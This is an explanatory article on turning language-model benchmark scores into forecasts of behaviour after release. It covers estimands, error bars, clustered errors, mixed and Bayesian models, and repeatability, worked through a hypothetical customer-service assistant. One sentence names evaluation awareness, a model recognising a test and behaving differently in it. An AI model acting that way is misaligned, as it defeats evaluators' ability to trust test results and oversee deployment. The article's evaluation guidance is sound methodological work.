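# Using benchmark results to predict how a language model will behave after release

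## What a benchmark score can be an estimate of

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs and a rule for scoring a model's responses. For a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, the inputs are usually questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and to judge whether a model is fit to release. Users will send requests that were not in the test, so a score helps with the release decision only to the extent that it predicts how the model will handle those requests.

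Statisticians have long worked on this kind of inference, from a few observed cases to many unobserved ones, but model evaluators often stop before making it. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) complain that too many evaluations end with a score and never consider how performance might generalize beyond the test set. The draft guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) covers defining objectives first, before running a test.

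### An assistant that scores 90.0%

A hypothetical company's customer-service assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, and the company is considering a candidate model to power it. An evaluator asks the model 1,000 test questions, four times each, and marks 3,600 of the 4,000 answers (90.0%) as successes. The evaluator finds no serious failures in 10,000 further test conversations. If the success rate stayed at 90.0% after release and each conversation contained one question, 100,000 conversations a month would go wrong. Each percentage point of error in the estimate would change that number by 10,000.

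The 90.0% describes 4,000 answers that already exist, and the figure alone does not settle what to infer beyond them. The statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated this problem in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) with a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool". The label could mean half by weight, at some unstated humidity, and it could refer to that blanket or to a month's production. A blanket whose bottom half is wool and whose top half is something else might also fit the label. Similarly, if refunds make up a tenth of the test, the candidate model could score 90.0% by failing every question about refunds and answering everything else correctly. A model that fails one time in ten on every subject would get the same score.

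### Samples and chance error

In statistics, a population is the whole set of cases someone wants to know about, and a sample is the part they observe. The estimand is the exact quantity an analysis tries to estimate, such as the success rate over a specified population. *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*, an essay in the Deming Institute's collection, gives the example of a shopper who judges a container of apples by its top layer. That layer is a good sample if the apples are well mixed, but a bad one if the grocer has put the best on top. Random selection serves the same purpose as mixing because it gives every unit in the population a known chance of being chosen.

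Even a properly random sample misses the population's rate by some amount of luck. Had the evaluator drawn another 1,000 questions in the same way, the score might have been 89.2% or 91.1%. The standard error is the typical size of such chance differences. For n independently drawn questions with one right-or-wrong answer each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ),

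where s is the observed success rate. With s = 0.9 and n = 1,000 this comes to about 0.0095, or just under one percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from 88.1% to 91.9%. The 95% belongs to the procedure: over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals computed in this way would contain the true rate. (Four answers to each question narrow the interval somewhat, by an amount that depends on how much the model's answers to one question vary.)

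All of this presupposes something for the repeated samples to come from.

### The output population

Miller supposes that the questions in a test are random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. This separates two quantities that people call the model's accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected score on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its expected score over the whole super-population. For a decision about release, it also helps to define the population of outputs that the benchmark samples from. This output population is the set of all outputs that a model would give to inputs drawn by a fixed rule, under fixed settings.

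What a benchmark score estimates depends mostly on the rule for selecting inputs, which evaluators most often leave unstated. One such rule is "every question that customers asked last month, each with an equal chance". If a benchmark's makers picked items by hand, there is no rule, so the evaluator has to imagine one, and more than one will fit. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) takes this problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An evaluator could describe success on a set of legal questions as success at "general legal reasoning", or as success at answering legal questions when the relevant text is provided. Both descriptions fit every item in the test, but they lead to different predictions about a request that requires the model to find current law. Adding more items written to the same template would not help anyone choose between them.

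The mix of easy and hard questions in a benchmark can change which model ranks higher. Binette and Reiter compared two small open models on a test of following formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. Which model is better at the task therefore depends on the mix. Llama scores higher overall if more than about 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral does if fewer are.

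The definition also has to include the model version and the sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, and gives an example. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly at the usual temperature is spread evenly across questions, from one third to one. Its expected score is then two thirds. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, which is right on three quarters of the questions, so the expected score rises to 75% although the model and the test are the same. The system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before every conversation) and the tools the model can use, such as a search of the order database, have to stay fixed for the same reason.

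The grader is the person, program or model that labels each output a success or a failure. Graders can define success differently, so the same outputs can have different success rates under different graders. The period matters because the other parts change over time. Customers ask different things in December than in July, and a search tool's results depend on what the database holds that day.

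The output population is an idealisation. It is unlimited, because the model can answer the same question repeatedly and each answer is a new draw. Its parts are also fixed, whereas a real company revises its prompt, its products and eventually its model. Assuming that nothing changes gives the evaluator a definite target to estimate, to which the formulas above apply, but a real month of conversations may not resemble that target.

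### When the score estimates the rate

The step from a score to a rate in the output population is what Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call a generalization inference. They write the error on the test data as

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ),

where f is the model, xᵢ a test input, yᵢ its correct label and ℓ a measure of how far the model's output is from that label. The quantity of interest is the expected error R(f) = E[ ℓ( f(X), Y ) ], the average over new cases from the distribution that supplied the test. If ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the candidate's R̂ is 10.0%, and R is its failure rate in the output population. In their account, R̂ is a sound estimate of R when the test data are independent of the model, when the items are independent draws from one distribution, and when there are enough of them. These conditions are sufficient,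 and weaker ones will sometimes do.

A test is clearly not independent of the model when its questions were in the model's training data, which evaluators call contamination. A less obvious kind of dependence arises when a developer tries many versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best on the same test. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this second kind does not always invalidate the inference, but it can greatly widen the margin of error.

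No one can test directly whether the items are independent draws from one distribution. The closest thing to a test comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that was for years the main benchmark for image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues built a new version by following the original collection method. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, although their ranking held. Recht and colleagues doubted that years of tuning against the old test had inflated the old scores, because the gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models. They attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled. If they were right, a team that was trying to follow the same method ended up with a noticeably different population. An evaluator who says only that test questions are "like the ones customers ask"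 has much less evidence that the two sets of questions come from the same population.

Random selection also has to apply to the right unit. Binette and Reiter simulate an evaluator comparing how well two models group 400 photographs by the person in them. The models are scored on whether they correctly identify pairs of photographs that show the same person. The evaluator draws 10 of the 40 people at random and checks all the pairs among their photographs. The full set has about 2.3 matching pairs for every 100 non-matching pairs, while such a sample has 10 for every 100. As a result, the evaluator picks the worse model 66% of the time. Similarly, a company that samples customers at random and reads everything they wrote does not have a random sample of conversations unless it adjusts for how often each customer writes.

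The number of items needed depends on the measure. In another of their simulations, Binette and Reiter compare two models that predict house prices in California districts, using random samples of 2,000 districts. Over all 20,640 districts, one model's typical error is about $200,000 and the other's is about $74,000, yet the worse model looked better in 75% of the repetitions. It went wrong mainly in a few unusual districts that the samples tended to miss, where it could predict prices in the negative millions. A success rate is less affected by rare, extreme errors because every failure counts the same. This is also a weakness, because a clumsy answer about opening hours counts as much as disclosing someone's bank account.

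The grader must also be correct, a requirement missing from the three conditions, which take the labels as given. Freiesleben and Zezulka come closest when they require the metric to reflect performance at the task the benchmark stands for, but that is a condition on a more ambitious inference, from the benchmark to that task. The ImageNet competition's metric is an example of how this can fail. It counted a prediction as correct if the official label was among the model's five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earned full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Suppose the assistant's true success rate is 85% and the grader passes every good answer and a third of the bad ones. The expected score is then 90%, and adding more questions would narrow the interval around that wrong number.

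### Describing a population and predicting a process

If every condition holds, the company has a good estimate of a rate in the output population, but it still has to decide what to do next month. Deming made a distinction here that he thought most textbooks missed. In an enumerative study, the action concerns the material the investigator sampled, as when a buyer assays samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for that shipload. In an analytic study, the action concerns the process that produced the material, so what matters is what the process will produce later, as when a farmer tests varieties of wheat to choose next year's seed.

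To tell an enumerative study from an analytic one, we can imagine a complete count. Provost (2011), restating the distinction for medical readers, describes an enumerative study as one about a frame, a list of identifiable units, where examining every unit would answer the question completely, within the limits of the measurement method. If the company re-marked every conversation from September, it would know how many of them failed, but not how many will fail in November. The decision to release is analytic because it depends on future conversations. The output population is unlimited, so it has no complete list to count, but in practice it behaves like the enumerative case because its parts are fixed by definition and the evaluator can reduce the sampling error as far as the budget allows.

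Deming held that in the analytic case it is "impossible to compute the risk of making a wrong decision". Results depend on the conditions of the test, such as the soil and rainfall in a test of wheat, and those exact conditions will not recur. No statistical method extends the results to conditions outside the range studied. When a large airline wrote to him that nine of its aircraft would have had 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, he asked how past tests could cover every condition to be met in the future. Deming still thought tests could help with prediction. A railway that hauled iron ore found over two years that the length of a train had little to do with the weight in each car, and its engineers relied on this in the years that followed because their knowledge of railways gave them confidence that it would still hold.

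Language models may be easier to predict than wheat in one respect. A company that has the model's file can run the same version next month with the same prompt and settings, whereas a farmer can't keep the rain the same. But the company can't control who uses the model or what they write about, just as the farmer can't control the rain.

The confidence interval of 88.1% to 91.9% accounts for chance in which 1,000 questions were drawn, but not for a lenient grader, a rule that favours easy questions, or a product launch in the second week. In *Statistical Intervals* (1991), Hahn and Meeker say that an essential first step is to establish that the data can be treated as a random sample from the population or process of interest. Otherwise, they caution, an interval may be "merely a lower bound on the total uncertainty".

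### Rates, deployment and consequences

People who quote a benchmark score in an argument about release tend to switch between three claims that need different evidence. The first is about the rate in the output population. The second is about the deployment population, meaning the outputs that the released system gives its users over a stated period, such as the 30 days after release. This population is finite, and someone could count its failures once the period is over, but until then any figure for it is a forecast. The forecast can be wrong because users' requests differ from the test items, because conditions change, or because the model recognises a test and behaves differently in it (evaluation awareness). The third claim is about effects on people, such as whether customers got their money back, gave up, or acted on a wrong answer. These effects depend on more than the outputs, since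 the same wrong answer does much less harm if a member of staff catches it.

Reynolds distinguishes more steps: benchmark responses, the outputs of an application built on the model, the work after human review, and the consequences. Reynolds argues that good evidence for two neighbouring steps does not automatically provide evidence for the whole. The steps have to match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or the link between them needs separate justification. Reynolds's preprint cites vendors of legal-research tools who advertised them as free of hallucinations (fabricated content) based on how they had built them. A later preregistered study found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Evidence gathered close to actual use can also make the benchmark redundant. If the company tries the candidate on a random sample of its own live conversations, the result may support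 the forecast without the 90.0% benchmark score.

### Writing the estimand out in full

Binette and Reiter propose a remedy from international guidelines for clinical trials, which require investigators to specify the estimand. In their version for machine learning, an estimand has a population, a strategy for acquiring and handling the data, a metric, and a method of aggregation. The table lists these parts for the assistant, with invented details, once for the output population and once for the deployment population.

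| Part | Output population | Deployment population |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Answers by the candidate to questions drawn with equal chance from all those customers asked last month, with the version, temperature, system prompt, tools and database as they stood on the test date | All conversations that the released assistant handles in the 30 days after release |
| Data acquisition and handling | 1,000 random questions, four answers each; two trained reviewers mark each answer and a third settles disagreements; a time-out is a failure | A random sample of live conversations under the same reviewing procedure; a handover to staff is a failure |
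| Metric | 1 if the answer resolves the question under the written marking guide, otherwise 0 | 1 if the assistant resolves everything the customer asked, otherwise 0 |
| Aggregation | Mean of the four marks for each question, then the mean over questions | Share of conversations |

The estimand in the middle column is the probability that the candidate, as configured on the test date, gives an answer that would pass the reviewing procedure, averaged over the questions customers asked last month. The right column differs from it in every row. Even if the customers were identical, the two rates could differ, because a conversation with three questions gives the candidate three chances to fail.

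Some of the entries are matters of judgement, and the handover to staff is the most contestable. A close parallel in clinical trials is the patient who stops treatment or takes a rescue drug halfway through, and the guidelines require investigators to decide in advance how such cases affect the estimand. Counting handovers as failures lowers the assistant's score even when it was right to hand over the question. Leaving them out inflates the score of an assistant that hands over whatever is difficult. Either choice is defensible if readers of the score know which one the evaluator made.

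The absence of serious failures in the 10,000 test conversations needs a separate estimand. Its metric ignores the ordinary mistakes that make up the 10.0%, and its aggregation should probably differ too. Two serious failures in a month of 1,000,000 conversations are a rate of 0.0002%, but the company may care more about the number of such failures, or the chance of having any.

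## Estimating a success rate and its uncertainty

The candidate's score of 90.0% depends on chance in two ways. The test could have drawn a different 1,000 questions, and the model might have answered the same questions differently. Miller separates these two sources of variation, which helps in planning a test because collecting more answers to the same questions reduces only the second.

### Variation between questions and between answers

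Miller writes the score on question i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the model's average score on the question over all the answers it might give, and εᵢ is the amount by which one particular answer departs from that average. If graders mark answers right or wrong, xᵢ is the model's chance of getting question i right. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the spread of each part. Var(x) is the variance of the averages xᵢ from one question to the next. E[σ²] is the variance of repeated answers to a single question, averaged over the questions. For n independently drawn questions with K answers each, the variance of the overall score is

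(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

The standard error is the square root of this quantity.

Suppose the candidate always answers 800 of every 1,000 questions correctly and has a 50% chance of answering each of the others correctly. Its average is 0.90, Var(x) is 0.04 and E[σ²] is 0.05. With one answer per question, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.09/1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points. With four answers per question, E[σ²]/K falls to 0.0125 and the margin falls to about 1.4 points. Even with unlimited answers per question, the margin would still be about 1.2 points, because Var(x) comes from the choice of questions, which repeated answers don't change.

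Miller advises raising K until E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x), after which more answers per question barely reduce the variance. The size of the reduction before that point depends on the test. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths, and the limit is two thirds. For the candidate, four answers reduce it by 42%, and the limit is 56%.

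Adding new questions reduces both parts of the variance. If each of the 4,000 answers had been to a different question, the margin would be 0.9 points instead of 1.4. Collecting more answers to the same questions is still often the better choice, because someone has to find each new question and work out what counts as a correct reply.

An evaluator can get this 0.9 by mistake, by treating the 4,000 answers to the 1,000 questions as independent observations and calculating the standard error as √(0.09/4,000). Miller warns against this because several answers to the same question are not independent. The correct procedure is to average the four marks for each question, take the standard deviation of the 1,000 averages and divide by √1,000. This does not require knowing E[σ²] or Var(x), but the repeated answers make it possible to estimate both. The variance of the four marks within each question,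 averaged over questions, estimates E[σ²]. Subtracting a quarter of that from the variance of the 1,000 averages gives an estimate of Var(x). An evaluator with only one answer per question cannot estimate the two separately.

On some tests, an evaluator can remove E[σ²] completely. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with its first token (the unit of text that it produces at each step), the evaluator can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct choice as the score. This gives the same precision as sampling an unlimited number of answers to each question. This method does not work for a customer-service reply, or for any answer that the model reaches by reasoning in writing.

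### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The 1.4-point margin applies to the success rate over all the questions from which the evaluator drew the 1,000. For the success rate on those 1,000 questions alone, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, so Var(x) drops out of the formula. The remaining variance is E[σ²]/(Kn), which gives a margin of 0.7 points at K = 4.

| Answers per question | Margin for generalized accuracy (points) | Margin for benchmark accuracy (points) |
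|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.2 | 0 |

Both margins are centered on the same 90.0%. Over 1,000,000 single-question conversations a month, the wider margin amounts to 14,000 failures either way and the narrower one to 7,000. Customers will ask questions that were not in the test, so the wider margin is the right one for the release decision. The narrower margin suits questions about the test items themselves, such as whether the model meets a contract that requires 89% on these 1,000 items.

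Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues build their analysis on this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). They tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). They also ran simulations, in which the true accuracy is known.

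NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the study, compares several ways of computing the intervals on GPQA-Diamond. A common method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy, because it includes the variation between questions. Running more trials per question narrows the interval for either quantity. For some pairs of models, the difference in benchmark accuracy was statistically significant but the difference in generalized accuracy was not, which means that one model did better on the published questions but the data did not establish that it would do better on similar ones.

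### Generalized linear mixed models

For generalized accuracy, the narrowest intervals in NIST's comparison came from a generalized linear mixed model. This is a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, such a model gives language model j's chance pᵢⱼ of answering question i correctly as

log( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = aⱼ − dᵢ,

where aⱼ is the ability of the language model and dᵢ is the difficulty of the question. The left side is the log-odds of success. It can take any value, so no combination of ability and difficulty produces a chance below 0 or above 1. A language model with an ability of 2.2 has a 90% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 2.2.

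The model is "mixed" because it treats each ability as a fixed number to estimate and the question difficulties as random effects, meaning draws from a distribution whose spread the analyst estimates. The random effects let the analyst generalize from the test's questions to other questions. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, from Mobility Engineering Technology, gives the example of military equipment whose performance shifts from one day of testing to the next. Treating the day as a random effect lets testers generalize beyond the few days they observed.

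Generalized accuracy is the chance of success averaged over the whole distribution of difficulties. It can differ a good deal from the chance on a question of average difficulty. If difficulties follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 2, the language model with an ability of 2.2 averages only about 80%, because hard questions lower its chance by more than easy ones raise it.

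The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. The evaluator uses answers from all 22 language models to estimate each question's difficulty and assumes a shape for the distribution, so less has to be estimated from any single model's scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions of a similar model for AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps). All of its random effects are assumed to be independent and normally distributed around zero. The candidate would violate the assumption of normality if it were certain to answer 800 questions correctly and had an even chance on 200 others, since a single bell curve describes two separate groups badly. The simplest model also assumes that a question is equally difficult for every language model. If the candidate fails on refunds only because its system prompt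 describes the refund policy wrongly, data from the 21 other models would mislead the evaluator about those questions.

Keller and colleagues found that the mixed model gave much the same accuracy estimates as simple averaging when its assumptions suited the data. The method also offers ways to check those assumptions, and its difficulty estimates can expose peculiarities in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. An evaluator who used such labels to balance a test might therefore not balance its difficulty for a model. A company with one candidate and 1,000 questions has fewer data to pool than NIST had, so it would probably gain less from the method, and the simple average of question averages is a reasonable default.

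### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the evaluator draws each question independently. Many benchmarks instead ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong, so each additional question about that passage adds less information than a question about a new passage would.

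Miller adjusts for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. With s̄ as the overall average, the adjusted standard error is

√( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same group, counted in both orders. If two questions in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, their products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products cancel out on average and nothing changes. If they are identical, each group counts as one observation.

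Miller used results for Anthropic's models to compare ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP's 9,622 questions provided about as much information as 1,030 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 about as much as 700. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading tests in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models are probably too narrow, because they ignore this grouping.

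The customer-service test could have the same problem. If the evaluator had sampled 250 past conversations and taken four questions from each, the 1.4-point margin would hold only if scores within a conversation were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 between those scores would raise the margin to 2.2 points, and identical scores within each conversation would double it to 2.8. The ratios for the three reading and mathematics tests vary too much to use as a general correction, so the evaluator has to record which conversation each question came from and calculate the adjustment from the data.

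### Why a lower temperature does not help

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers to a question more alike, which reduces E[σ²]. It also risks changing the average, as discussed in defining the output population, and Miller points out that it can simply move the variation into Var(x). In the example where the chance of success on true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature zero turns each chance above one half into certain success and each chance below it into certain failure, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, but at temperature zero the evaluator can no longer reduce it by collecting more answers to each question.

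Something similar could happen to the candidate. Suppose that at temperature zero it always succeeded on 100 of the 200 uncertain questions and always failed on the other 100. The score would still be 90.0%, but Var(x) would rise from 0.04 to 0.09, and the margin for generalized accuracy would stay at 1.9 points however many times the evaluator repeated the test. At the normal temperature, four answers per question reduce the margin to 1.4 points.

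In practice, temperature zero does not even guarantee identical answers, although the model should then always choose the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes how commercial services still return different answers to the same request. The main cause is the varying load on the server, according to a passage from the post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison (2025)). A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how many requests arrive at once. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round each intermediate result, the order can change the total slightly. For example, 10²⁰ + 1 − 10²⁰ can give 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 1 gives 1. When two tokens are almost equally probable,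 a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Thinking Machines wrote replacement routines whose results do not depend on batch size, and used them to get repeatable output from a small open model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the routines to SGLang, a program for running language models, with an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original version. SGLang also lets an operator fix the random seed of each request, so that output is repeatable even above temperature zero. Repeatable output helps people find faults and check each other's results. It does not make the estimate more precise, because a hundred copies of a reply produced with the same seed are still only one draw from the replies the model might give to customers.

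### Equal averages with different repeatability

Two models with the same score can fail in different ways. The table compares the candidate with two other hypothetical models that also average 90%, each tested on 1,000 questions with four answers per question.

| Model | Chance that all four answers to a question are right | Margin for generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on 900 questions, always wrong on 100 | 90% | 1.9 |
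| The candidate: always right on 800, even chance on 200 | 81% | 1.4 |
| 90% chance on every question | 66% | 0.9 |

The model whose answers vary most when a question is repeated has the narrowest margin of error. All of its variation is between answers to the same question, and averaging four answers per question reduces that variation. A narrow confidence interval therefore doesn't mean that a customer who asks the same question twice will get equally good answers.

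In NIST's analysis, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, but their performance differed more across the table problems. With right-or-wrong marks and equal averages, some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because the average fixes the sum of the variance within questions and the variance between them.

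In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured repeatability in agents. The paper covers 15 models, while an earlier account by the same group, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), reports 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The researchers ran every task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in them.

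Their measure of outcome consistency averages (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Small models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the service allowed it, so the usual randomness in choosing words can't explain the inconsistency of those models. They caution that this setting may make agents look more consistent than they would at a higher temperature.

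The measure also slightly overstates the agents' consistency. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0.64, but five runs per task would give about 0.71 on average, because a few runs tend to understate how much results vary. The evidence comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each (the software that connects a model to its tools), so it is better support for a general warning than for a forecast about any one product.

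The difference matters in practice, according to the Princeton comment, because a company can find and fix failures that always occur on the same tasks, or send those requests to staff. The comment argues that failures that move from task to task rule out reliable deployment. That is too strong for uses where someone can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, because a second attempt will often fix an occasional failure but never a permanent one. A customer who receives wrong advice about a refund usually can't tell that it's wrong, so the comment's concern is reasonable for the assistant.

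### Small test sets

With only 26 tasks, sampling error is large. If an agent scored 90% with the candidate's mix of variation, five runs per task would leave a 95% margin of almost 9 points. The margin also becomes unreliable, because using 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many observations. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) criticize error bars like Miller's on these grounds in *HiBayES*, and give 20 to 30 observations per group as the rule of thumb for conventional methods. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, where a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

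The weakness is easy to see when an evaluator looks at one type of question. Suppose the test contains five independent questions about warranties, and the candidate answers each one once and gets all five right. The observed rate is 100% and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if five answers were enough to establish the true rate with certainty.

Bayesian methods avoid this by starting from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the new data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution. If the evaluator's prior is equivalent to ten earlier answers, nine right and one wrong, the five new successes raise the estimate to 14/15, or 93%. A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from about 77% to nearly 100%.

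HiBayES is a software package for hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate much of the prior from the data. The evaluator treats the success rates for warranties, refunds and deliveries as draws from a shared distribution, and estimates that distribution and the individual rates together. With this method, called partial pooling, the estimate for each type of question also depends on results from the other types, especially when that type has few questions.

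Luettgau and colleagues applied such a model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It estimated success rates of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). With this many questions, the ordinary formula gives nearly the same intervals for those rates, 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues say that conventional standard errors are much narrower than their intervals, but they are comparing one standard error with a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on each side.

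The overall figures differ more. Averaging over all 8,025 answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning, whereas the hierarchical estimate is about 66%, midway between the rates for the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues consider 78% an overestimate, but it could be the right figure for a company whose customers ask five reasoning questions for every coding question. Choosing the weights is part of defining the estimand, and no statistical method can determine what they should be.

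The choice of prior matters most for small tests. Under the prior in this demonstration, the domains are expected to differ by about 0.1 in log-odds, which is less than two percentage points at an accuracy of 80%. Thousands of answers were enough to outweigh that prior and show a gap of 37 points. With only twenty answers per domain, the prior would have pulled the estimates of two very different rates close together. Luettgau and colleagues answer the complaint that priors are subjective by pointing out that analysts state them openly, so others can criticize them. They recommend simulating data from the prior to see whether it implies plausible scores. A careful evaluator of a small test would also report the result under two or three different priors.

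### More variation than the binomial predicts

If every answer had the same 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the number of correct answers would follow a binomial distribution. Overdispersion is variation beyond what that distribution predicts. An evaluator who has several answers to each question can check for it by counting how many questions the candidate got entirely right or entirely wrong. With four answers to each of 1,000 questions and a uniform 90% chance, the candidate should get all four right on about 656 questions and all four wrong on practically none. If it instead were certain to answer 800 questions correctly and had a 50% chance on each attempt at the other 200, it would get all four right on just over 810 and all four wrong on about a dozen. The variance in the number of correct answers per question would then be 0.84, or 2.3 times the binomial variance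 of 0.36.

The beta-binomial model allows for this by letting each question have its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) cites earlier studies that used the model to describe overdispersion in benchmark results, and develops a version that mixes several beta distributions. A mixture can represent a test like the candidate's, in which the outcome is nearly certain for one group of questions but not for another. On real benchmark data, estimates based on five trials per task tracked a reference based on 80. The same method can estimate how much performance depends on a prompt's wording by treating different wordings as the units that vary.

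With agents, much of the additional variation comes from the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks and measured the reliability of rankings as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. When they ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. When they ranked models alone and treated the scaffold as something that could have been different, reliability fell to between 0.148 and 0.841.

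More tasks would do little to correct this. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark approaches

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n_a),

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MA is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and n_a is the number of scaffolds. The number of tasks no longer appears. In their data, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. This is the same kind of floor that Var(x) sets under repeated answers, one level higher. Most of their benchmarks from one leaderboard had only two scaffolds and none had more than three, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

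The customer-service company will release one model in one scaffold, so it can leave the variation between scaffolds out of its margin of error as long as it keeps using both.

### When nobody drew the questions at random

The margins for generalized accuracy all assume that questions are drawn at random from a wider set, but people pick the questions in most benchmarks by hand. A critic can reasonably object that no such set exists, so there is no generalized accuracy for a margin of 1.4 points to apply to.

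An evaluator who accepts the objection can still report benchmark accuracy. Estimating it requires only repeated answers to the same questions under fixed settings, and the candidate's margin of error is 0.7 points. However, the estimate covers only the benchmark's 1,000 questions, which customers may never ask.

For agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues instead treat the tasks as draws from the process that the benchmark's makers used to write and grade them. The result then applies to the wider set of tasks that the same process would produce. The researchers state that generalizing to new tasks of this kind does not establish that a benchmark represents real use. Under this reading, the interval estimates how much the score would move if the same people made another test in the same way. This is useful because a difference between models that could vanish with the next batch of questions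 is a poor basis for choosing one. But the estimate assumes that the makers can repeat their process, and the drop in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet suggests that they may not be able to.

The objection is strongest against public benchmarks. A company with records of its customers' questions can choose 1,000 of them at random, which makes the assumption true for the month those records cover. The 1.4-point margin is then the sampling error in the candidate's success rate on last month's questions.

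## Testing whether a new model is better than the current one

A company that already runs an assistant has to compare the candidate's score with the current model's, because customers will keep getting answers from the current model if the company rejects the candidate. Suppose the current model scores 88.5% on the same 1,000 questions, again with four answers to each. If the candidate's 1.5-point lead is real and each conversation contains one question, switching would prevent 15,000 failures a month.

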